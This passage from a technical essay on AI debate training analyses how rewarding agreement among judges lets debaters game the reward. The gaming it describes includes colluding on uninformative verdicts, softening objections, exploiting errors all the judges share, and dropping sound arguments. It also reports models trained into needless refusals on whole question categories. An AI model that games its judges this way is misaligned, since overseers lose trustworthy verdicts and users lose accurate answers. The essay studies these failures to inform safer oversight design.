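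Ruth and Omar have reached an uninformative equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing alone and their reports no longer depend on what they see. Waggoner and Chen show that such equilibria are virtually unavoidable without verification. Honesty may be an equilibrium too, but Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that it typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest reward in the original form of peer prediction.

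People do find these equilibria. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment with a peer-prediction scheme, run as a repeated game. Participants under the scheme coordinated on uninformative reports. Most players were consistently truthful when the scheme was absent, so it damaged reports that would have been honest anyway.

Other experiments found that participants reported honestly. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that one of these experiments let participants choose among many possible reports, which makes it harder to coordinate on an uninformative one. A judge deciding between two debaters has only two possible reports to choose from.

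### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

One repair subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. In the scheme that Shnayder and colleagues analyse, two people answer several questions. They gain a point for matching on a shared question and lose a point if their reports on two different questions match. On average they earn

payment = P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions)

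Two judges who both give the same fixed verdict on every question always match, and they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two judges who each vote yes 55% of the time and match on 70% of the questions score 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) shows that uninformative reports are still an equilibrium under this scheme. But they score zero, so honest reporters do better.

The guarantee holds only if the questions are statistically alike and the judges don't know which ones earn the bonus and which the penalty. With more than two possible reports, one judge seeing a signal must also make it less likely that another judge sees any different signal. Shnayder and colleagues checked this last condition on 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another. It held for about a third of the assignments with three possible grades and for none with more. A student who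 thinks an essay deserves a 1 may expect the next grader to give it a 1 or a 2, so graders can gain by agreeing to report both as a 1. They remove this incentive by counting positively correlated grades as matches.

Two further assumptions fit debate badly. The first is that people can report everything they observe. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo and Kash, 2025) shows that most equilibria of several well-known schemes disappear when they can't. A judge who reads a whole debate and returns one of two verdicts observes more than they can report. The schemes also assume that reporters care only about their payment. This assumption fails for a reviewer who wants to send a restaurant more business, and it would also fail for a debater rewarded for winning, who has a stake in which verdict the judges give.

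The most serious difficulty is that people can coordinate on something irrelevant. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give the example of students who grade essays by length or formatting, which they can judge at a glance. Such grades agree closely and vary from essay to essay, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the reward. Gao and colleagues prove that if people can see such cues, no scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward, unless its designer knows the statistics of the reports in advance.

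The same repair fails to catch the softened debates about city policy. When both debaters soften, all five judges vote alike on every question, but the verdict differs from question to question. Any two judges match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones. The score is the difference, 0.5, which is the maximum for two possible verdicts. When both debaters contest, the judges split three to two, so two randomly chosen judges match only 40% of the time on the same question and the score falls to −0.1. The repair would catch the softening only if the judges' shared opinion favoured the same answer on every question.

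Debaters write the text that the judges read, so they can also put a cue there themselves, whereas a grader has to find one in the essay.

### The Bayesian truth serum and other repairs

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks everyone for a forecast of the other answers as well as an answer of their own. A judge's verdict then scores

log(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

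and the judge earns further points for an accurate forecast. Suppose 60% of a large panel votes for the congestion charge, and the judges had predicted 50%. A vote for the charge scores log 1.2, or 0.18, and a vote against it scores log 0.8, or −0.22. If everyone votes for the charge and everyone predicted this, the score is log 1, or zero.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A judge who favours the charge expects more support for it than a judge who opposes it does, and so expects that support to exceed the average prediction. This assumes that all judges start from the same prior beliefs and update them correctly. According to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, the original guarantee also needs an infinite number of participants. Later versions work with small panels, but judges can still coordinate on cues that take little effort to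 observe.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend spot checks instead, in which a teaching assistant grades a few of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant on those essays and a fixed reward on the rest, so they have nothing to gain from matching one another. This takes fewer checks than schemes that combine spot checks with peer prediction. Developers could similarly mix in questions with known answers, if the debaters couldn't tell which ones they were. For the congestion charge, developers would have to appoint a trusted panel and accept its opinion as the standard.

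Peer prediction has already served as a training reward for language models. In the method of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small model called the expert predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

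The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The result is the best evidence so far that a reward computed without ground truth can favour true answers.

The guarantee covers a model that deceives while the others are honest, but not collusion. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive, although a much smaller expert did better. The method also worked better in mathematics, where the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80, than in the humanities, where it was 0.02. Humanities questions are closer to the ones that lack an answer key.

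### A pull towards the starting model

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) deals with empty agreement in another way. Its game has two players, both based on a language model. The generator receives a question, and a coin toss decides whether it is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score if the guess is right.

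The players could score perfectly with an arbitrary code, such as one where the generator gives false answers when asked for correct ones and the discriminator labels those false answers "correct". To prevent this, Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty that discourages each player from moving away from the original model. The players then adjust to each other step by step until they settle. Because the original model already links the word "correct" with true answers to some extent, they tend to settle on an agreement that keeps this link.

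The method reranks possible answers without changing the model's parameters. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed one with 540 billion on several benchmarks.

A similar penalty would restrain the debaters in the invented example, but only up to a point. If it applies to the choice between contesting and softening, each debater settles at

odds of softening = starting odds × exp((0.5w − 0.3) / λ)

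where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the debaters initially soften in 10% of debates, and w = 0.8. With λ = 0.1, they end up softening in 23% of debates. With λ = 0.02, the figure is 94%.

The penalty can preserve the starting model's tendency to contest claims, but it can't create that tendency. The Consensus Game also benefits from the starting model's factual knowledge, but on the congestion charge, the model may have only a prior opinion to return to.

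### What bland argument looks like

A debater can soften an objection without saying anything false. Suppose one debater forecasts that a congestion charge will cut traffic, based on results from a city that opened a metro line in the same year it introduced its charge. The opponent could contest the forecast by pointing out that the metro line may explain the drop in traffic. A softened objection would say only that all forecasts involve some uncertainty, which no judge will dispute but which gives them no reason to vote either way.

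Softening can also happen over several speeches. The opponent mentions the metro line, the advocate changes the subject, and the opponent never mentions the line again. Both then close by saying that the city must balance mobility with fairness, which supporters and opponents of the charge both accept. A judge who reads quickly may think the two sides found common ground.

Such text makes judges agree only if they share a default opinion. If they don't, the debaters would have to find another way to unite them. AI judges may often share a default, since *DS@GT ARC at Touché* found the strongest agreement among judges from the same model family.

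Models can express strong agreement without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. With friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of their replies, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, the range was 9.5–19.3%. A separate model that read only the text mostly gave the same ratings, so the wording of the replies had changed along with the reported agreement. Yet the models' final choice matched their first one in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

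The experiment shows that tone can change how much debaters appear to agree while their positions stay almost the same, and judges see only the text. It doesn't show what training would do, because these models weren't rewarded for agreeing. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with a reward for winning, it almost stopped conceding.

### Models trained to write consensus statements

Research on consensus statements gives some reason for optimism. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a group of people with different political views would endorse. A reward model predicted how much each member would like a candidate statement, and the system used these predictions to pick one. People preferred the chosen statements to the best opinions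 written by group members more than 65% of the time.

Another test suggests that the statements weren't merely bland, though bland statements might also have won that comparison. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. A bland statement would have been as acceptable to them as to the members whose opinions were included.

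The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), added a round of criticism in which participants commented on a draft and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and more informative. The successful statements incorporated minority objections while respecting the majority position. Optimising for approval evidently doesn't always produce vague statements, at least when the people concerned can criticise the draft.

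Mediation is only partly comparable to debate. A mediator succeeds by finding what people can accept and may reasonably leave the rest aside, while debaters are supposed to expose the points the decision depends on, including disagreements that no wording will resolve.

Bridging-based ranking looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X, is the best-known example. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its model of how a reader rates a note:

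rating = average + reader's leniency + note's helpfulness + (reader's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The formula's last term accounts for support that comes only from the note's own side, and the platform shows notes whose helpfulness score remains high after that. If applied to a panel of judges, the formula would give debaters little credit for winning over every judge in just one camp. It would still reward them for text that every camp finds harmless, because it has no term for how much a reader learns.

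### Telling earned agreement from unforced concession

Defenders of an agreement reward can reply that judges should also agree when good arguments have settled the point in dispute. Suppose the advocate of the charge answers the objection about the metro line with figures from a second city, which introduced a charge and built nothing. Having lost the point, the opponent drops the objection and turns to the cost for shift workers. The judges who had doubted the forecast now accept it.

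Researchers can check whether a debate produced the judges' agreement by changing what the judges see. They can first ask the judges to vote without reading the debate. If the votes are already unanimous, the debate did not produce the agreement. Researchers can then delete the figures from the second city. If those figures settled the dispute, some judges should go back to doubting the forecast. This second test measures responsiveness, or whether the verdict changes when decisive evidence is added or removed. The softened debates would fail both tests, since the five judges vote the same way whether or not they read the debates.

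Another test adds a new debater that is rewarded only for winning. It reads the finished debate and contests the claims its side left unchallenged. In the invented example, replacing a debater that softens its disagreement with one that contests claims raises that side's average vote from 50% to 80%, so the judges' original agreement did little to settle the question. The test can also mislead, because the new debater may win votes by bluffing, as critics have done against weak judges. Researchers would have to check whether its objections were sound or had already been answered.

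Researchers could also trace each concession to its cause. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), each debating model keeps a structured record of its claims, its evidence and the assumptions behind them. Every item has a label and a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item that supports it. The model revises its position by editing items individually. Researchers could use such a record to check whether a claim became weaker after an objection to its evidence or disappeared without being challenged.

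Rewarding models for looking good in the record would make it less reliable. Giovannelli and Kent score a position by the average strength of its claims, multiplied by n/(n + 1) for n claims. Three claims with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.525. If the model drops the weakest claim, the score rises to 0.6, even if that claim was the most worth arguing about.

Some disagreement among judges should remain even after a very good debate. If three judges favour the congestion charge and two oppose it because they give more weight to the hospital cleaner's costs, an agreement of 0.6 accurately reflects their values. Debaters rewarded for agreement would be penalised for that score, and they could raise it by leaving out the cleaner's costs.

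## How debaters can raise agreement through errors the judges share

A debater can raise agreement and win at the same time by finding an argument that every judge wrongly believes, whereas softening its arguments means giving up attacks that could win votes. Suppose all five judges in the congestion charge debate trust exact figures. The advocate says the charge will cut traffic by 18.4%, citing a forecast in which most of that drop is an assumption. All five judges vote for the charge. The advocate's share of the vote and the agreement are both 1, so its reward is 1 whatever the weight w on agreement.

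The opponent could explain where the figure came from, but the agreement reward weakens its reason to do so. If it doesn't challenge the figure, it wins no votes but still receives w for the judges' agreement. If it exposes the figure, the debate becomes an ordinary contest again, and the opponent receives 0.5 + 0.1w. Exposing the figure therefore gives the opponent a higher reward only when w is below about 0.56. At w = 0.8, it receives 0.80 if it stays silent and 0.58 if it objects.

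A panel gives some protection, because a phrase that fools only one judge in five changes only one vote, and training does little to reinforce it. But debaters can still exploit biases that all the judges share. If one draft in 50 contains an argument that fools the whole panel, the problem will barely show up in an ordinary evaluation. Yet a developer who draws 64 drafts has a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of including at least one such draft. If honest drafts rarely win every vote, a developer who keeps the draft with the highest agreement will usually keep one that fools the panel.

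### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians measure the damage from shared errors with the effective number of votes. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If the judges erred independently, averaging J of them would divide the variance of the error by J. With correlated errors the variance shrinks less, to (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J of its original size. The panel is therefore worth

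effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation ρ | Effective votes from nine judges | Limit for a panel of any size (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Even a small correlation between judges' errors means that adding judges soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes an average of standardised errors, so it fits raw error rates exactly only when the judges' errors have equal variances. The formula also doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, and nobody can compute it without an answer key because it counts errors. On the congestion charge, researchers can see only how often the judges' votes coincide, and they can't tell from votes alone whether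 the judges share a mistake or a sound reason.

### How strongly AI judges' errors correlate

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that.

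All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, no better than the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some pairs are ambiguous, so a judge who disagrees with most people on them may not be wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

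*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

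In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Acting as a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. A debater that shares a false belief with its judges may therefore win by arguing for it sincerely. When one model plays both sides, the critic may hold the belief too.

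More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were right 63% of the time and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes for a debater to exploit, but an argument that exploits one judge's mistake is more likely to fool the others too.

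These correlations come from ordinary texts that nobody had optimised against the judges. Training would concentrate on the cases where the judges fail together, so a ρ measured beforehand may be a poor guide to the panel afterwards. Measuring ρ again after training would not always reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a vulnerable group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

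### Twelve verdicts that switched off a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examines what a model learns from judges that share an error. In 814 training runs, the researchers taught two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore raised the expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions, and the researchers tested the models on different questions.

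The graders included an answer key, a much stronger model, and five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that judged without seeing the right answer. These five estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When they accepted everything above 0.5, they let through so many wrong answers that the models being trained learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge's 0.96 probability for "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic was too low for the answer to be accepted at this setting.

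The judges were least confident about states that no longer exist. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that did not appear in the training questions. After training with any one of four strict judges, it refused to name 89–98% of them, but only 1–6% of the present-day capitals it had known. Qwen refused to name 53–82% of the former-state capitals it had known. Strictness explains part of this. When the researchers trained with the answer key instead, but rejected right answers at random until the models abstained as often as they did with the strict judges, Llama refused to name 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%.

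The training set contained only twelve questions about capitals of former states that each model answered correctly. To test whether these twelve decided the outcome, Yue and Vance copied one strict judge's rejections, set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Former-state capitals Llama then refused | Former-state capitals Qwen then refused |
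|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The models could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 95% of the questions it had refused after training with a strict judge, and Qwen correctly answered 90%.

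A majority vote of all five judges did not help. At the same strictness, it rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve answers and ten of Llama's, and training on its verdicts removed 85% of the category for Qwen and 95% for Llama. The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases, compared with 17–29% when the first judge accepted it.

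The jury was more accurate overall than its individual judges. Given one right and one wrong answer by Llama, it ranked the right one higher 90% of the time, compared with 82–87% for single judges. A developer choosing a grader by overall accuracy would have picked the jury and still lost the category. A more lenient jury might have done less harm, since at one such setting it rejected only two and four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

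### Why the totals looked normal

A team tracking accuracy and abstention would have noticed nothing unusual. Per 100 new questions, models trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. The totals were close because the judges' models refused more questions of the kinds their judges doubted and fewer of other kinds. The researchers found the loss by sorting the refusals by kind of question and comparing them with what each model had known before training.

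Yue and Vance also tried a majority-vote reward, which used neither labels nor a judge and had no built-in bias about kinds of question. They drew 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those trained with the answer key, and they lost only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals.

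The vote worked because the models could already answer much of the material correctly, and their answers tended to be consistent when they were right. On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Qwen was often confidently wrong, and using its vote did 3.4 points worse than using the answer key. A stricter cutoff fixed this, but choosing it required some labelled questions. On the congestion charge, 32 matching answers would show only that the model consistently takes the same position.

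### What carries over to debate

The models gave answers of a few words, had no opponent and could not argue for their answers, so this was not debate training. The jury experiment rewarded an answer when a majority of the jury accepted it and gave nothing extra for unanimity.

A policy learns which kinds of output the judges doubt and applies what it learned to new cases. This is the result most likely to carry over to debaters, who receive the same sort of signal. Suppose every judge gives slightly too little weight to the circumstances of particular people and slightly too much to city-wide averages. A debater that brings up the hospital cleaner then loses a little more often than one that cites average journey times. After enough debates on different public policies, it may stop mentioning people like the cleaner, even when the judges would have listened. Yue and Vance saw this kind of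 exaggeration in Llama, which refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted.

In principle, an opponent should raise the argument that the other debater left out, but the opponent learns from the same judges and has also been losing votes when it makes that argument. If both debaters drop it, the judges have less to disagree about, so agreement rises, and the transcript contains no refusal to count.

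When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. By analogy, rewarding an invented fact about one city's traffic should do little damage in other debates. The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Form can vary far more in a speech than in a one-word answer, so a debater can probably learn and reuse a style more easily if all the judges favour it, such as exact figures or a confident tone. Impersonating the judge, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, was a trick of this type.

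A debater can also tell the judge why Rome is the right answer, which nobody could do in the experiment, and a probability of 0.96 needed to rise only slightly to clear the threshold. Debate may therefore remove mild doubts, but some biases could survive it. Nobody has tested which of the two is more common. Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in open-ended requests but could not test it because the judges' rejections there did not fall into categories.

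### What juries have done in debate experiments

Juries of AI models have judged real debates, though not during training. Prasad and Nguyen gave their 60 policy debates to six judges, two copies each of three models. The judges were unanimous in 23 debates. One judge dissented in 11, two dissented in 19, and the remaining seven split three to three. Average agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for six judges voting at random. A debater trained on this jury would have had plenty of room to raise agreement.

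The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had written the motions to be balanced and rotated the models between sides. The opposition may have had the better arguments on these six motions. But most of the motions proposed a new rule, such as recall elections for state governors, and if the jurors shared a preference for the status quo, that would produce the same result. Without right answers to check against, Prasad and Nguyen could not tell which explanation was correct, and they left the jury's verdicts out of their main findings. If the cause was a shared preference, a debater that chose its own recommendation could win more votes and raise agreement by advising against change.

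*DS@GT ARC at Touché* reports a clearer case, because official annotators judged the same debates as the AI judges. A user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the debating model agreed, although it was supposed to take the other side. The annotators failed the response on all four criteria: how informative, truthful, relevant and clear it was. All six AI judges passed it on all four.

Across the whole task, the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a correlation of 0.84, and those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had one of 0.77. These are correlations between scores, not errors, so they partly reflect cases where the judges were right together. The judges' consensus differed from the annotators' view most on truthfulness. Developers who rewarded agreement on this panel could not have detected that gap from the judges' scores alone.

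### Which kinds of diversity reduce shared error

Supporters of panels can reply that the judges in these studies were too similar. The evidence partly supports this, but the differences between judges that are easiest to arrange help the least.

Asking one model repeatedly is the weakest way to get judges whose errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94–0.97 for repeated runs of Qwen3 and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax. Changing the instructions or retraining the judge doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues found the same correlation whether judges had the same prompt style or different ones, and retraining a judge from another random seed added only 0.11 effective votes. Kohli found that asking judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

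Mixing model families helps in some studies. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined panels on reasoning problems, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data. The table compares the error correlations from these two studies with those from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues, whose figures here are for frontier models on one benchmark.

| Study | Judges from the same family | Judges from different families |
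|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Even at the lowest figure in the right-hand column, a panel of any size has at most about three effective votes. In Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

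Judges' errors were more independent when the judges differed in ability or in how readily they committed to a verdict than when they only came from different model families. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family shared just as many errors with the main judge as one from the same family. Pairing a model that often held back from a verdict with a more decisive one made the errors more independent.

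Adding weaker judges to make a panel more independent can make it less accurate. On one benchmark, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier judges alone. On another, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% against 68.0%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *SynthAVE*, however, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge.

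People are the most promising addition to a panel of AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. It is an open question whether a panel of both people and models would do better still, but there is good reason to expect it, because a trick would have to work on both groups. If one draft in 50 fools all the AI judges, and one in 50 independently fools all the people, one in 2,500 fools everyone. The chance that at least one of 64 drafts fools the whole panel is then about 2.5%, compared with 73% for the AI judges alone.

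That calculation depends on the two groups having different weaknesses. But people also tend to trust exact figures, so the forecast of 18.4% might persuade both groups. A long training run tries far more than 64 drafts and builds on whatever succeeds, and few teams could afford human verdicts on every draft.

*JuryProbe* (2026) has risky unanimous verdicts on factual claims checked against evidence instead of adding more judges. In the congestion charge example, someone could read the forecast and discover that its assumptions already contained its result. But no document could settle whether the judges had given too little weight to the cleaner.

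## Rewarding consistent verdicts: confidence without correctness

Developers without a varied panel of judges can run one judge several times on the same question and reward the debaters when the verdicts match. This measures how firmly the judge leans towards one side. Debaters can therefore raise the score by strengthening the judge's existing lean, whether or not that side is right.

### Why the leading side gains

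If a judge picks side A with probability p, verdict consistency is p² + (1 − p)², which has slope 4p − 2. At p = 0.7 the slope is 0.8, so speeches that raise p by one percentage point raise consistency by about 0.8 points. At p = 0.3 the slope is −0.8, so lowering p raises consistency. Consistency is lowest at p = 0.5, where the slope is zero, so moving p in either direction raises it.

Stronger leanings can still make verdicts more accurate if most of those leanings favor the correct answer. The table compares two invented judges on 100 questions with known answers.

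| | Judge who mostly leans the right way | Judge who mostly leans the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right verdict on 70 questions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a right verdict on the other 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy before training | 61% | 39% |
| Accuracy once every lean is certain | 70% | 30% |
| Consistency before and after | 0.56, then 1 | 0.56, then 1 |

The accuracies move in opposite directions while the consistency scores are identical, so a team that saw only consistency could not tell which judge it had.

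Adding a win reward doesn't always protect the side that is behind. If a debater wins a share q of the runs and consistency has weight w, its reward is

reward = (1 − w) × q + w × (q² + (1 − q)²)

At w = 0.5, a debater that wins 20% of the runs receives a reward of 0.44, and one that wins 10% receives 0.46. Winning 90% would raise the reward to 0.86, but training proceeds in small steps, and below 25% each small improvement lowers the reward. At w = 0.8, this happens below about 44%. The problem disappears only when w is 1/3 or less. At higher weights, a debater arguing against the congestion charge could learn to drop a sound objection that the judge seldom accepts instead of explaining it better.

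### The sharpening theorem

The closest experiments have no debaters and reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Some variants weight the answers by confidence or pool them across reworded versions of a question.

With two possible answers and three samples, this majority-vote reward moves p in the same direction as rewarding two verdicts for matching, and the speeds differ only by a constant factor. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows that the majority-vote reward changes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), at an average rate proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Differentiating the consistency formula with respect to the log-odds gives exactly twice that expression.

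He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where this leads. They start from a reward with a KL penalty of strength λ. If training reached the ideal solution at each step, a leading answer with probability p would move to

new p = p × exp(1/λ) / (p × exp(1/λ) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(1/λ), and the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion. Suppose λ = 1 and a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and a few other answers the remaining 5%.

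| Full updates | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 92% | 7% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The theorem assumes that the leading answer stays the same and that every update makes at least some minimum progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of the leading answer converges to 1. With full updates, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by exp(−1/λ) at each step, or 0.37 in the example. Real updates go only part of the way, so convergence takes longer.

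He and colleagues checked this on four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 answers to each problem at every step. The answer that was most common at the start had a share of only 7–15%. It remained the most common throughout, and after 50 steps its share was 98.5–99.8%.

The KL penalty prevents less of this than one might expect, because in the theorem it penalizes distance from the model as it stood just before each step, so the total distance can keep growing. A penalty on distance from the original model would stop the example at 80%, but that limit depends on λ. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a λ of 0.001 in its own experiments, and at that strength the stopping point would be indistinguishable from 100%.

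### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run used the majority-vote reward and another used the true answers. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

The team suspected their settings were at fault, so they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five label-free rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every combination. When they combined the choices that had helped most, it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

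All five rewards favour answers the model is confident about, but they failed in different ways depending on how they measured confidence. Performance declined slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

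To see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Votes can diverge further from the true answers on harder questions. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained directly on the test problems, with either votes or true answers as the reward.

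| Test | Accuracy before | After training on votes | After training on true answers | Share of the possible gain from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |

Because the model practised on the test itself, the true-answer scores are a ceiling rather than a measure of general ability. On AIME, the share of samples that agreed rose faster when the model trained on votes than when it trained on true answers. Accuracy levelled off at about step 125, after agreement had reached its limit. Yang and colleagues then weighted votes by the model's confidence and gave less weight to questions on which the samples had become too uniform. Their best version improved average accuracy by about two points, but most of the gap between training on votes and training on true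 answers remained.

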